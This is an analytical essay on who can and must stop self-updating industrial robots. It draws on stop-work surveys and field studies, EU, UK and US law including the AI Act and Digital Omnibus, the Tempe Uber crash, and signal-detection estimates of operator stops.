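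In another survey, also reported by EHS Today, 93.5% of frontline oil and gas workers said they speak up when a colleague departs from safe practice. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because someone who speaks up now and then can truthfully answer yes to a general question while letting most unsafe acts pass. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and the firm behind the lower figure sells intervention training.

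Workers' reasons for staying silent are fairly consistent. SHRM, the American association of personnel managers, lists being new to the job or the crew, intimidation, and colleagues who say they have always done it this way. *Why Workers Stay Silent About Safety Risks at Work*, a survey by the safety supplier TRADESAFE, reports that 36% of respondents, and 47% of those in manufacturing, said deadlines had pressured them to bypass safety procedures. TRADESAFE has a commercial interest in the subject, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

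All of these surveys concern stopping people. Someone who stops a robot doesn't have to worry about offending it, which removes one common deterrent, but they might still offend a supervisor whose output target suffers.

Field observation is more encouraging. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) draws on three months of fieldwork at a water utility, during which one researcher rode along with six repair crews, ten operators in all. The crews often stopped work. Operators working alone handed at least part of almost half their jobs to another crew, and crews stopped at least one job on more than half of the observed days.

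The crews rarely thought of stopping as a safety decision. They stopped because another crew had better tools or more people, because the job would outlast the shift, or because the repair would cut off customers' water at dinner time. Handing a job back was easy because nobody asked them to justify it and the dispatchers expected some jobs to come back.

Safety checklists had much less effect. Five of the six crews said at least one checklist they filled in that day contained items that were impossible to carry out. They went ahead anyway, because the next crew would have faced the same problem. The researcher saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once, when a crew working inside a rail corridor needed a railway observer. Stopping helped in that case because someone could arrange for an observer to come.

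Havinga and colleagues studied one organisation with an unusually relaxed attitude to stopping, and they count every unfinished job as a stop, whether or not it was dangerous. Their figures therefore can't be compared with the survey results. But their explanation that people stop when they can see a better way to finish the job is convincing. The title of an earlier study, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018), describes the opposite situation.

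A factory could apply this to a learning robot by giving the operator a way to keep work moving after pressing the button. If the plant can return the robot to last week's version within ten minutes, or move the boxes to another line, a stop disrupts little work. If the only option is to wait two days for the manufacturer, most operators will probably let the robot run.

### Should the people who profit from running the machine control the stop?

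Wallace's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, an essay in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, argues that the dashboards, model registries and risk frameworks companies have bought only let people see a problem. Wallace, who runs AI and data governance at the software company Adobe, writes that the ethics officers and councils who see it can usually only advise. The decision to shut a system down belongs to someone whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets.

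Adobe named an owner for every AI system and set up a central steering committee to handle escalated problems. The committee reports to the trust and security organisation, so the person who can say no does not work for the person who benefits from approval. Wallace offers no data on how well this works or how many companies lack someone with that authority. *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* (Duffus and May, 2026), also an opinion piece, makes a similar claim about banks.

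The offshore accidents provide better evidence. Transocean based 60% of its rig employees' bonuses on cost-related items and 20% on safety. Twelve of 13 performance evaluations of BP staff involved in the Macondo well used cost savings as a measure of performance. The investigators found no evidence that bonuses directly rewarded anyone for putting off maintenance, so these figures don't show that the incentives caused a particular decision.

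Black Elk's emails show that a manager inside the business could stop work. In February 2012 the operations supervisor cancelled an upgrade when the workers were already in place, partly to look for a way of doing it without welding on the platform. In June he wrote that he was "bending the rules" by letting the platform keep producing in its current condition, and explained that he knew how important production was to the company. In November, with a deadline approaching, the upgrade went ahead with welding, and the explosion followed.

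The main objection to moving the power to stop a machine elsewhere is that distant people act late and know less. A palletising robot that places a box every five seconds will place 60 more during a five-minute phone call. The water utility's dispatchers often could not tell from a customer's description what a job needed, and had to send a crew to look. Central reviewers can also become a bottleneck. MIT CISR, a research centre at the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a financial company that went from unchecked use of generative AI to paralysis, and whose employees then started using it without approval again.

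Independence doesn't guarantee better judgement. On the Deepwater Horizon, a mudlogger from another company, Sperry Sun, monitored the well alongside Transocean's drillers. According to Hopkins, he had mostly the same data on his screen as they did, and he missed the problem too.

I doubt one person is the right holder for every stop, but the objection to a single holder is much stronger for some stops than for others.

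When a roller catches a sleeve, only someone beside the machine can act in time, and that person does not need a committee's approval to stop it. Deciding whether the machine should still be running the same software a few days later is less urgent, so there is time to phone someone outside the production department. The operator can contribute to that decision by describing what the robot is doing. Adobe's arrangement allows for some of this, since it has a central committee and a named owner for each system.

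### The robot that changed on Monday

A palletising robot stacks boxes behind a light curtain. Since a weekend update, it has moved each box along a new path, about 20% faster than before. There has been no alarm, injury or near miss. The operator, who has worked beside it for three years, is uneasy.

She may be right. With the same load and braking force, an arm moving 20% faster needs 44% more distance to brake. She cannot tell by watching whether the light curtain is now too close or the installer left enough margin.

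In a typically organised plant, the possible holders of stop authority might compare like this:

| Possible holder | What they have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A button within reach and three years of watching the old path | Information about the update and the tested limits; permission in practice, if stops count against her; a clear duty, since no danger is imminent |
| Shift supervisor | The same button and formal permission to stop the line | Information, having not watched the path; freedom from the output target |
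| Plant safety officer | Permission, a duty to investigate, and a manager outside production | Information, until someone calls; a control within reach of the office |
| Manufacturer's support engineer | The update history and movement data | Information about where people stand; permission to halt a customer's production |
| Integrator | The original risk assessment and stopping-time measurements | Ability; any continuing duty, if the contract ended at handover |
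| Outside auditor | Knowledge of the limits the robot passed under | Ability; information about the change before the next visit |

The operator's permission depends on how the plant treats stops that turn out to be needless. Suppose one in a hundred changes like this is dangerous. An operator who stops the robot every time will stop it needlessly 99 times out of 100. If each check takes 20 minutes and the robot handles one box every five seconds, each stop means 240 fewer boxes, or 24,000 fewer for each dangerous change found. A company might gladly accept that loss to avoid a crushed arm. But if it judges operators by their output, the lost boxes will count against her and she will get no credit for preventing the accident.

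Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* accepts discomfort as a valid reason to stop work. If the employer investigates and finds the workplace safe, the article suggests moving the worker somewhere more comfortable. That makes sense for someone who is afraid of heights, but if the worker was uneasy because a machine had changed its path, the move could replace the only person who noticed the change with someone who has never seen the earlier path.

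The safety officer could have the stopping time measured that afternoon and compare it with the figure from the installation. But he doesn't know that the path has changed, and the operator hasn't called him, because nothing has gone wrong.

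## Who may stop the machine under the law

The operator of the palletising robot can press her emergency stop whether or not the law permits it, because the circuit works regardless of her reasons. The law affects what happens to her afterwards and whether anyone else has to act if she does nothing.

In the European Union, two bodies of law affect who may stop a machine. Product law governs how manufacturers build machines and contains nearly all the rules about machines that learn. Nearly all the rules about who may stop work are in workplace safety law, which governs how employers run their plants. The two hardly refer to each other, which causes most of the difficulties described below.

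### What the machine has to allow

The European Union's machinery law is product law. From 20 January 2027, its design requirements bind the manufacturer when a machine goes on sale or into service, so they do not apply to a robot arm that a plant installed in 2025 unless someone substantially modifies it.

The law requires each workstation to have a control that stops some or all of the machine's functions, depending on the hazards there. Where several machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop any connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, such as the conveyor that feeds the palletising robot. A manufacturer may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not stop the machine any sooner than the normal stop.

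Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping, even if the power supply or network connection fails. A manufacturer therefore can't let a learned controller delay or cancel a stop.

The rule that confines a "self-evolving" machine to its defined task and movement space does not stop it from speeding up within them. A robot could stack the same boxes 20% faster without leaving its movement space. The extra speed could still breach the ban on hazardous self-made changes, but nobody would know until someone measured the stopping time. The law also requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct such a machine so that it stays safe, but does not say who may correct it. This could mean a technician reloading last week's model or the manufacturer sending a new one.

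The rules on information are more useful to the operator. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep this information easily accessible at all times. It must also collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, legitimate or not. The operator of a new robot should therefore be able to see on Monday morning that it is running version 42 instead of version 41. This assumes that the learned path planner counts as software the robot needs to operate safely. A manufacturer could argue that it doesn't, because the light curtain protects people whatever the planner does.

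Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate what it is about to do, and why, in a way operators understand. A robot that lights up its next path on the floor could comply without showing that the path has changed since last week.

Besides the five-year log of safety software versions, a self-evolving control system must allow the recording of data on how its software-based safety systems reach their decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. Both records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This law gives the plant's safety officer no right to read either record. A plant could try to bargain for access when it buys the robot, but the word "exclusively" gives the manufacturer a reason to refuse.

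### The worker

The *Council Directive of 12 June 1989 on the introduction of measures* (1989) is the European Union's basic law on safety at work. It sets minimum rules that each member state must write into national law and protects workers who stop work in two situations.

The law gives workers two rights when there is serious and imminent danger. The first is to leave. If the danger is also unavoidable, the employer must enable workers to stop work and go to a place of safety, and may not put those who leave at a disadvantage. The second is closer to a right to stop the machine. If the worker or anyone else is in danger and the worker cannot contact their immediate superior, the worker must be able to take appropriate steps with the knowledge and technical means available. The employer may not penalise the worker for this unless the worker was careless or negligent.

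The second rule fits a case such as a sleeve caught in a roller, but neither rule fits the palletising robot, because nobody is in its path and the operator can reach the shift supervisor by phone. She would hardly break the law by pressing the button, since the machinery law provides emergency stops for "impending" as well as actual danger. But the directive does not clearly protect her from a supervisor who resents the lost output.

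As a worker, she must also immediately tell her employer about any situation she reasonably considers a serious and immediate danger, and about "any shortcomings in the protection arrangements". The duty to report shortcomings fits her case best because it applies even when the danger is not urgent. A light curtain that is too close for a faster arm is a shortcoming, though she can only suspect that it is too close. Safety representatives can read the employer's risk assessment, ask for measures and appeal to the authorities, but the directive does not give them the power to halt a machine themselves.

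British law gives more protection to a worker who turns out to be wrong. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who take appropriate steps against a danger they *reasonably believed* to be serious and imminent. A worker who hits the emergency stop because a robot lunges towards a colleague is probably protected, even if the manufacturer designed the robot to stop short.

The American rule protects workers who refuse dangerous work, but does not address halting machines. Under OSHA's regulation 29 CFR 1977.12, an employer may not punish a worker for refusing a task if the worker acts in good faith, has no reasonable alternative, and reasonably fears death or serious injury. The danger must also be too urgent to remove through the normal enforcement channels, and the worker must have asked the employer to fix it where possible. The US Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool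 Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), where two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen high above a factory floor less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it to his death. An operator whose only evidence is that the robot moves differently from last week would have a much weaker claim.

### The deployer

The deployer can stop its own machine for any reason, so for the deployer the interesting question is when it must.

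Under the 1989 directive, the employer must ensure safety "in every aspect related to the work" and adjust its measures as circumstances change. It must train workers when equipment changes, and the training must cover new or changed risks. Except in special, justified cases, the employer may not ask people to resume work while a serious and imminent danger remains. So a plant manager who knows that the weekend update changed the robot's path probably has to reassess the risk and brief the operator. The directive sets no deadline for this and does not require the employer to stop the robot in the meantime.

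The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a firmer duty for some machines. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of "high-risk" AI systems must suspend use of a system if they have reason to consider that it may present a risk even when they use it as instructed. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The danger does not have to be imminent. The Act takes its meaning of "risk" from general product law, where it means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose.

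Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14, its counterpart for manufacturers, requires that those people be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Together, the two articles would have provided a control, permission to use it and a duty to do so, which make up most of stop authority.

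### What the Digital Omnibus did to these duties

Neither article will now apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the machinery law from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. For high-risk AI in Section B products, only the Act's rules on classification and real-world testing and some closing provisions apply.

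The European Commission is due to add the replacement requirements to the machinery law by August 2028 through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by the legislators. These rules must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

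The list leaves out Article 26, so the requirement for a stop control can enter the machinery law this way, but the deployer's duty to suspend use cannot. This may be because the Commission is to put the new rules in the annex on design and construction. That annex binds manufacturers, so a duty on the factory that uses the machine would not belong there.

Even the Article 14 requirement for human oversight could be left out. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists risk management, data governance and several other key obligations that must carry over, but not human oversight. Its list is not exhaustive, and the legal text clearly covers Article 14. EUROGIP notes more generally that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

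Trade unions object to the whole arrangement. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record exists to show the driver or a safety representative why the system failed. Ståhl and Romani argue that the Omnibus leaves such safeguards unsettled until 2028. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but those standards can't add protections that the law doesn't contain.

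They are right about standards, but they overstate two other points. They write that the machinery law has "no equivalent AI-specific obligations". It does have some, including rules on movement space, self-made changes and recorded decisions, but nothing comparable on data governance or bias. The forklift example is still fair. If the forklift's braking system counts as self-evolving, the law requires a record of its decisions, but that record is for the authorities, not the driver.

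The AI Act's high-risk rules had not yet taken effect for machinery and were due to start by August 2027. The same Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in other regulated products, such as lifts and toys. Workers would have waited just as long if machinery had not been moved, but because of the move they lose Article 26.

Industry groups object mainly to duplicated requirements. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release from the digital industry's lobby group, welcomes the end of "double conformity assessment" and estimates that a typical small or medium-sized firm would save up to €600,000 in the first year. The estimate is based on a report by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, an investment firm's policy arm, both of which have an interest in a high figure. CECIMO's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* adds that overlapping and possibly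 conflicting paperwork could delay certification. Before the deal, the German machine builders' association VDMA argued that the machinery law already contained proper safety requirements. It wanted a complete move or none, because a partial one might cause more confusion than it removed.

The argument is reasonable for manufacturers, who would otherwise have had to satisfy two sets of design rules for one machine. But it doesn't explain the loss of Article 26, which binds the factory that uses the machine and has nothing to do with conformity assessment. Employers already have a general duty to keep workers safe, which is the best defence of that loss, but the duty doesn't specify when to switch a machine off or require the employer to warn the manufacturer, who could then warn the other 999 customers with the same software.

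Until 2028, manufacturers of machines with AI have to work from the machinery law's general requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that they must base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

Article 26 would probably not have covered the palletising robot anyway. The AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs an outside conformity assessment, and a robot with a learned path planner and a conventional light curtain usually doesn't need one.

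### The remote supervisor

A driverless cart in a warehouse may have nobody beside it to press a stop button. For such "autonomous mobile machinery", the European Union's machinery law provides for a supervisor, who monitors the machine remotely but not continuously. Through the supervisory function, the supervisor can only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must send the supervisor enough information for a complete and accurate view of its operation, and an alert when an unforeseen or dangerous situation requires intervention. It must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

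A deployer therefore can't save money by switching the function off. It could still give one supervisor fifty carts, since the law doesn't limit how many carts a supervisor may have or how long the supervisor may take to respond. The cart's own control system has to perform the safety functions by itself, so the supervisor is a backup, like an emergency stop.

The function must allow the supervisor's commands only when the supervisor can see the cart's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. This makes sense for starting or moving a cart, but read literally, it also applies to stopping one. A supervisor whose camera had just failed would then lose the remote stop when it was most needed.

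Other provisions reduce the problem. A protective device that is no longer fully effective must itself give a stop command, and a failed camera might count as an inactive supervisory function, in which case the cart could not continue. A sensible manufacturer would add an automatic stop for both failures and keep the remote stop available throughout, even though this departs from the letter of the rule. The planned guidance on the machinery law would be a good place to settle this.

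The legal requirement for a remote supervisor covers only mobile machines, so it does not apply to an arm bolted to the floor, even one that runs all night in an empty hall.

### The manufacturer

A manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine it sold does not comply with the machinery law must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it or recall it, as appropriate. If there is a risk to health or safety, the manufacturer must also immediately inform the national authorities.

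This duty could arise quickly for a fleet that sends its data to the maker. Suppose the maker of 1,000 picking robots sees that the new version takes 0.4 seconds to stop, when the safety documents allow 0.3. The maker now has reason to believe that 1,000 machines are unsafe, while each customer knows at most that an operator is uneasy.

The law's remedies were designed for physical goods. Withdrawal keeps unsold machines off the market, and recall gets sold machines back. Bringing the robots into conformity could mean sending out the previous software version, which might take an hour. None of these remedies gives anyone the power to switch off a robot in somebody else's factory. Article 20 of the AI Act goes a little further by listing *disabling* a system among the corrective actions a provider may have to take. But neither Article 20 nor Article 26 is on the list of provisions that the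 Commission has to carry over.

The machinery law does not forbid remote disabling either, so whether a supplier may do it depends on the contract. A customer who rents a robot with a software subscription may have agreed that the supplier can suspend it, but one who bought the robot outright may not have. The law does limit how a manufacturer may build such a function. A remote connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, and no moving part or held workpiece may fall. A remote command that cuts the power while an arm is holding a 20-kilogram box over a walkway could break both rules.

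The clearest legal right to disable someone else's equipment belongs to creditors. Under section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the US states have adopted, a creditor whose loan is secured on a machine may make it unusable after a default. The creditor does not have to go to court, as long as there is no breach of the peace. A manufacturer that financed the sale could use this right if the plant missed its payments, but not to stop a dangerous robot at a plant that paid on time.

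### The state inspector

Public officials differ greatly in how quickly they can stop a machine.

| Official | What the official has to establish | Who orders the stop | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance authority | The product presents a risk to health or safety | The authority, acting against the manufacturer, importer or distributor | After a "reasonable period" that depends on the risk |
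| British health and safety inspector | In the inspector's opinion, the activity involves or will involve a risk of serious personal injury | The inspector | Immediately, if the notice says so |
| US workplace inspector (OSHA) | Death or serious harm could reasonably be expected immediately, or before normal enforcement could remove the danger | A federal court, at the request of the Secretary of Labor | When the court issues its order |
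| US mine inspector | Death or serious harm could reasonably be expected before anyone could correct the condition | The inspector | Immediately |

In Britain, an inspector can stop a machine by issuing a prohibition notice under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The inspector does not have to find that anyone has broken the law or that the danger is imminent. An inspector who measured the palletising robot's stopping time and found the light curtain 160 mm too close could therefore shut the robot down that afternoon. The employer can appeal to a tribunal, but the notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal decides otherwise.

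An OSHA inspector who finds a dangerous machine cannot order it stopped. Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets the inspector warn the workers and the employer about an imminent danger, and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court. The court can order the machine stopped without hearing the employer first, but such an order lasts at most five days. Many employers would presumably switch the machine off once an inspector had told their staff that it might kill them, but an employer who refuses can keep it running until a judge orders it stopped.

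Section 107 of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 requires an inspector who finds an imminent danger in an American mine to order people out of the affected area, without a court order. An inspector could therefore immediately clear everyone away from a dangerous loading robot at a quarry. If an identical robot were in a warehouse across the road, the inspector would need a court order, because a different statute covers that site.

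In the European Union, market surveillance authorities oversee products rather than workplaces. They deal with "economic operators", a term that covers manufacturers, importers and distributors but not the factory using the machine. They evaluate the product, then require corrective action. If none is taken, they restrict the product's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled. They can also act when a machine meets every requirement but still presents a risk, which could matter for a robot whose planned learning has made it unsafe. National labour inspectorates are responsible for ordering a particular plant to stop a particular robot. Their powers vary, and the 1989 directive requires only that member states ensure "adequate controls and supervision".

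These authorities have the best legal access to information. They can request the software logs, the recorded safety decisions and, if they need it to check conformity, the source code. But they have to make a reasoned request, so somebody must first give them a reason to look at that robot.

### A change with no visible danger

None of the rules above makes an unaudited change of behaviour a ground for stopping a machine. Each requires a danger, or at least evidence of a risk. An operator who says only that a robot has changed since its last assessment meets none of these tests, even though that change may be the most important fact about the robot.

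The nearest thing to such a rule is in another European law, Directive 2009/104/EC on work equipment. It requires a competent person to carry out a special inspection of certain equipment after exceptional circumstances that could make it unsafe, such as "modification work". Replacing a gearbox clearly counts as modification work, but it is much less clear that a robot learning a faster path overnight does. The directive also does not expressly require the equipment to stand idle until it has been inspected.

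If every change were a ground for stopping, a fleet that receives a new model every night would have to stop every morning, and most of those stops would reveal no fault. Manufacturers might respond by sending fewer updates, including the ones that fix faults. A narrower rule could require the deployer to stop a machine when nobody has checked its displayed software version against the safety distances on that site. The machinery law already requires the display, and the check for the palletising robot would involve measuring one stopping time.

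Member states could make such a rule without waiting for the Commission. Article 5 of the machinery law allows them to set their own requirements for protecting workers who use machines, provided these do not allow anyone to modify a machine in a way that conflicts with the law. A national rule about when a plant must leave a robot switched off would seem to qualify.

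## Whether a person can tell that a changed machine has become dangerous

An operator who sees a new version number on Monday knows that the software has changed, but not whether the machine has become more dangerous. Until somebody measures that, the plant depends on the people beside the machine to notice. A simple argument suggests that they won't:

1. A person stops a machine on recognising a danger.
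2. People recognise danger by comparing what the machine is doing with what it normally does, which they have learned by watching it.
3. A machine that changes its own behaviour makes that knowledge out of date.
4. Its operator will therefore miss real dangers that look normal and stop harmless movements that look strange.

People miss dangers, though often for a reason unrelated to updates. There is much less evidence that they stop machines because of harmless new behaviour.

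### What makes people press the button

*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which professional dancers improvised with robot arms while two team members stood by with emergency stop buttons. Once, an arm replayed the wrong recorded movement and came surprisingly close to a table, and the operator pressed the button. Another time, the operator looked on uncomfortably while a dancer brushed their back against a robot. A stranger would probably have found the contact more alarming, but the team had come to explore physical contact with the robots, and nobody had expected the arm to move towards the table. These are two moments from one art project, but they fit the idea that people judge a movement against what they expect.

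People can recognise some dangers without knowing anything about the controller, such as a roller that has caught a sleeve. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, had 41 people sit in a chair while a small humanoid robot walked towards them, and asked them to click a mouse to stop it at the closest distance they found comfortable. Twenty-seven of them had never dealt with a physical robot. When the robot held its arms out 45 cm in front of it, people stopped it 31 to 36 cm further away than when its arms hung down. They could see the longer reach and allowed for most of it, though the robot's hands still ended up 9 to 14 cm closer to them than its body had been with the arms down. However, the participants were judging how close the robot could comfortably come, which may be closer than is safe.

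The objection is weaker for a hand near a moving arm. This is always an emergency beside a fenced industrial robot, but it happens all day beside a robot that shares a bench with people. The worker there stays calm because the arm has always slowed down in time. Whether it will today depends on the controller, and the worker can judge only from the arm's past behaviour. Even an expert can't see other dangers, such as a longer stopping time, until something makes the robot stop. So the objection holds for dangers in plain sight, where a software update matters least to the person watching.

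### What an update does to experience

The best evidence that updates make people's knowledge out of date comes from a game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Online workers inspected boxes on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Always accepting the advice would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so players could only make money by learning which boxes the AI got wrong, for instance the blue squares.

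Halfway through the 150 rounds, the experimenters raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. If the new version made no new kinds of mistake, the players' scores went up. If it made mistakes on different boxes, scores fell below their level with the old, less accurate version, because the players had to learn the AI's weak spots again.

They did learn them, because the game showed the result after every box. An operator rarely gets such feedback about danger. A robot can run for months with its light curtain too close before anyone walks through the beam at the wrong moment.

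Experience can also make people slower to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels and could step in once per tunnel when they thought it was in trouble. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others. They reacted to visible signs, such as a robot stalled beside a wall, while people who knew more about robots gave it time to recover. Waiting was reasonable there, because a stuck robot hurts nobody. But an operator who has learned that a robot arm always recovers from a wobble may wait just as long after retraining has changed how the arm recovers. This is an inference, because Jiang and colleagues did not test a robot that changed.

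There is little evidence that harmless changes lead people to stop a machine needlessly. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a field study of a coffee-making robot, reports that 42.86% of repeat users reacted when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong. People evidently notice harmless changes, but the reactions described were remarks, smiles and a thumbs up. The percentages are also all multiples of one seventh, so the group may have been as small as seven people. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) found that 54 participants lost more trust in a robot when its failures varied than when it repeated the same kind of failure. An update that replaces a familiar fault with an unfamiliar one might therefore make people warier, though the experiment measured participants' opinions and not whether they would stop the robot.

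People also get used to how a machine behaves. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), participants reacted less strongly to each further mistake. After an update, an operator may well be uneasy about the machine's new path for a few days and then get used to it, whether or not it is safe.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Even an operator who knows the current version perfectly has to pay attention. The longer people watch for a rare event, the less likely they are to notice it, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises findings that people also detect fewer events when the events are rarer, and that they check a machine less as it becomes more reliable, which is called automation complacency. Operators will therefore tend to pay less attention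 to a learning machine as it improves.

People can miss defects in an AI agent's work and still be confident in it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each, to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor may therefore learn very little by asking the operator whether she is sure the robot is fine.

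A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group is tiny, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Skill in Python helped, with beginners catching 17% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If that carries over to factories, an operator who understands braking distances may be more useful than one who has only spent years working beside robots.

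This finding may not carry over well to machine operators. A swinging arm is easier to notice than a fault in a line of code, but these participants had nothing to do except get the code right, while an operator usually has other work to do.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car, driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

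The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her correctly or predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it delayed emergency braking for one second. Uber had designed it this way to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over. After that second, the software would brake at its maximum only if this could still prevent the crash, and it no longer could. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

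That left the operator to prevent the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash.

The investigators gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but did not treat it as one person's lapse. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. In less than a year of infrequent video checks, Uber had caught 18 of its operators breaking the phone rule. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, removing the colleague who might have seen the pedestrian or told the operator to put the phone away. The report concludes that humans are "very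 poor" at monitoring automation for its failures.

The Tempe crash can be a good argument against relying on a person to step in, but it does not show that people's knowledge goes out of date. The operator did not need to understand the software to recognise a pedestrian in the road, and the NTSB expressly ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor. She was looking at her phone, so telling her about the latest update would have made no difference.

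### How long a person needs

Research on self-driving cars also gives some idea of how quickly people respond. Takeover time runs from the moment a car asks its driver to take control until the driver first consciously steers or brakes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and cites an analysis in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Reports from four manufacturers' real cars gave an average of 1.14 seconds. Most studies find that some drivers take far longer than the average.

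An arm moving at one metre per second travels 2.7 metres in 2.72 seconds, and 1.1 metres in 1.14 seconds, before it begins to brake. Pressing a button is simpler than taking over a car in traffic, so a worker with a hand on the button could be faster. But takeover time is measured from an alert, and a worker beside a robot usually has to notice the danger unprompted.

The same problem occurs with software. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes incidents in which users saw that something was wrong but could not intervene in time. A person can't be the main protection for someone already within reach of a fast arm. An operator can reasonably be expected to notice, over an hour or a shift, that the robot is moving in a way that needs checking.

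### How many stops would be justified

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must tell signs of real trouble from everything else. How well the person does this depends heavily on how rare the trouble is.

Suppose that a robot is dangerous in one hour out of 10,000. Its operator is very good and stops it in 90% of the dangerous hours and in only 1% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented for illustration. The probability that any particular stop is justified is

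P(danger | stop) = (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.009

In 10,000 hours she makes, on average, 0.9 justified stops and about 100 nuisance stops, so fewer than 1% of her stops are justified. At 2,000 working hours a year, she makes about 20 nuisance stops a year. If dangerous hours occur at random, there is a 37% chance that she works for five years without meeting one. A 90% detection rate therefore seems generous, because she may never have seen the danger she is supposed to recognise.

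This doesn't mean she should stop the robot less often. If each check takes 20 minutes, 100 nuisance stops take 33 hours, or 0.3% of the running time. But she and her supervisor see a hundred stops that found nothing, and under pressure to produce she will probably become more reluctant to stop it.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of what that reluctance would cost. In its standard version, safe and dangerous hours each follow a bell curve of how alarming they look, and the operator stops the robot above some threshold. The distance between the two curves measures how well she can tell them apart. It comes from her detection and false-alarm rates, converted into standard deviations:

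d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.01) = 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.61

If she raises her threshold until half of her stops are justified and d′ stays the same, she will catch only about 36% of the dangers. To do better, she needs to tell danger from novelty more easily, and information about the update could help.

| What the operator knows | Dangerous hours in which she stops it | Safe hours in which she stops it | Justified stops in 10,000 hours | Nuisance stops in 10,000 hours | Share justified |
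|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the update | 90% | 1% | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Nothing, and the new movements alarm her | 90% | 5% | 0.9 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Which new movements are harmless | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| The same, but the notice has made her too trusting | 50% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 10 | 5% |

In the last row, the share of justified stops is five times as high as with no notice, but she misses half the dangers. A plant that judged its change notices by the number of nuisance stops would count this as a success.

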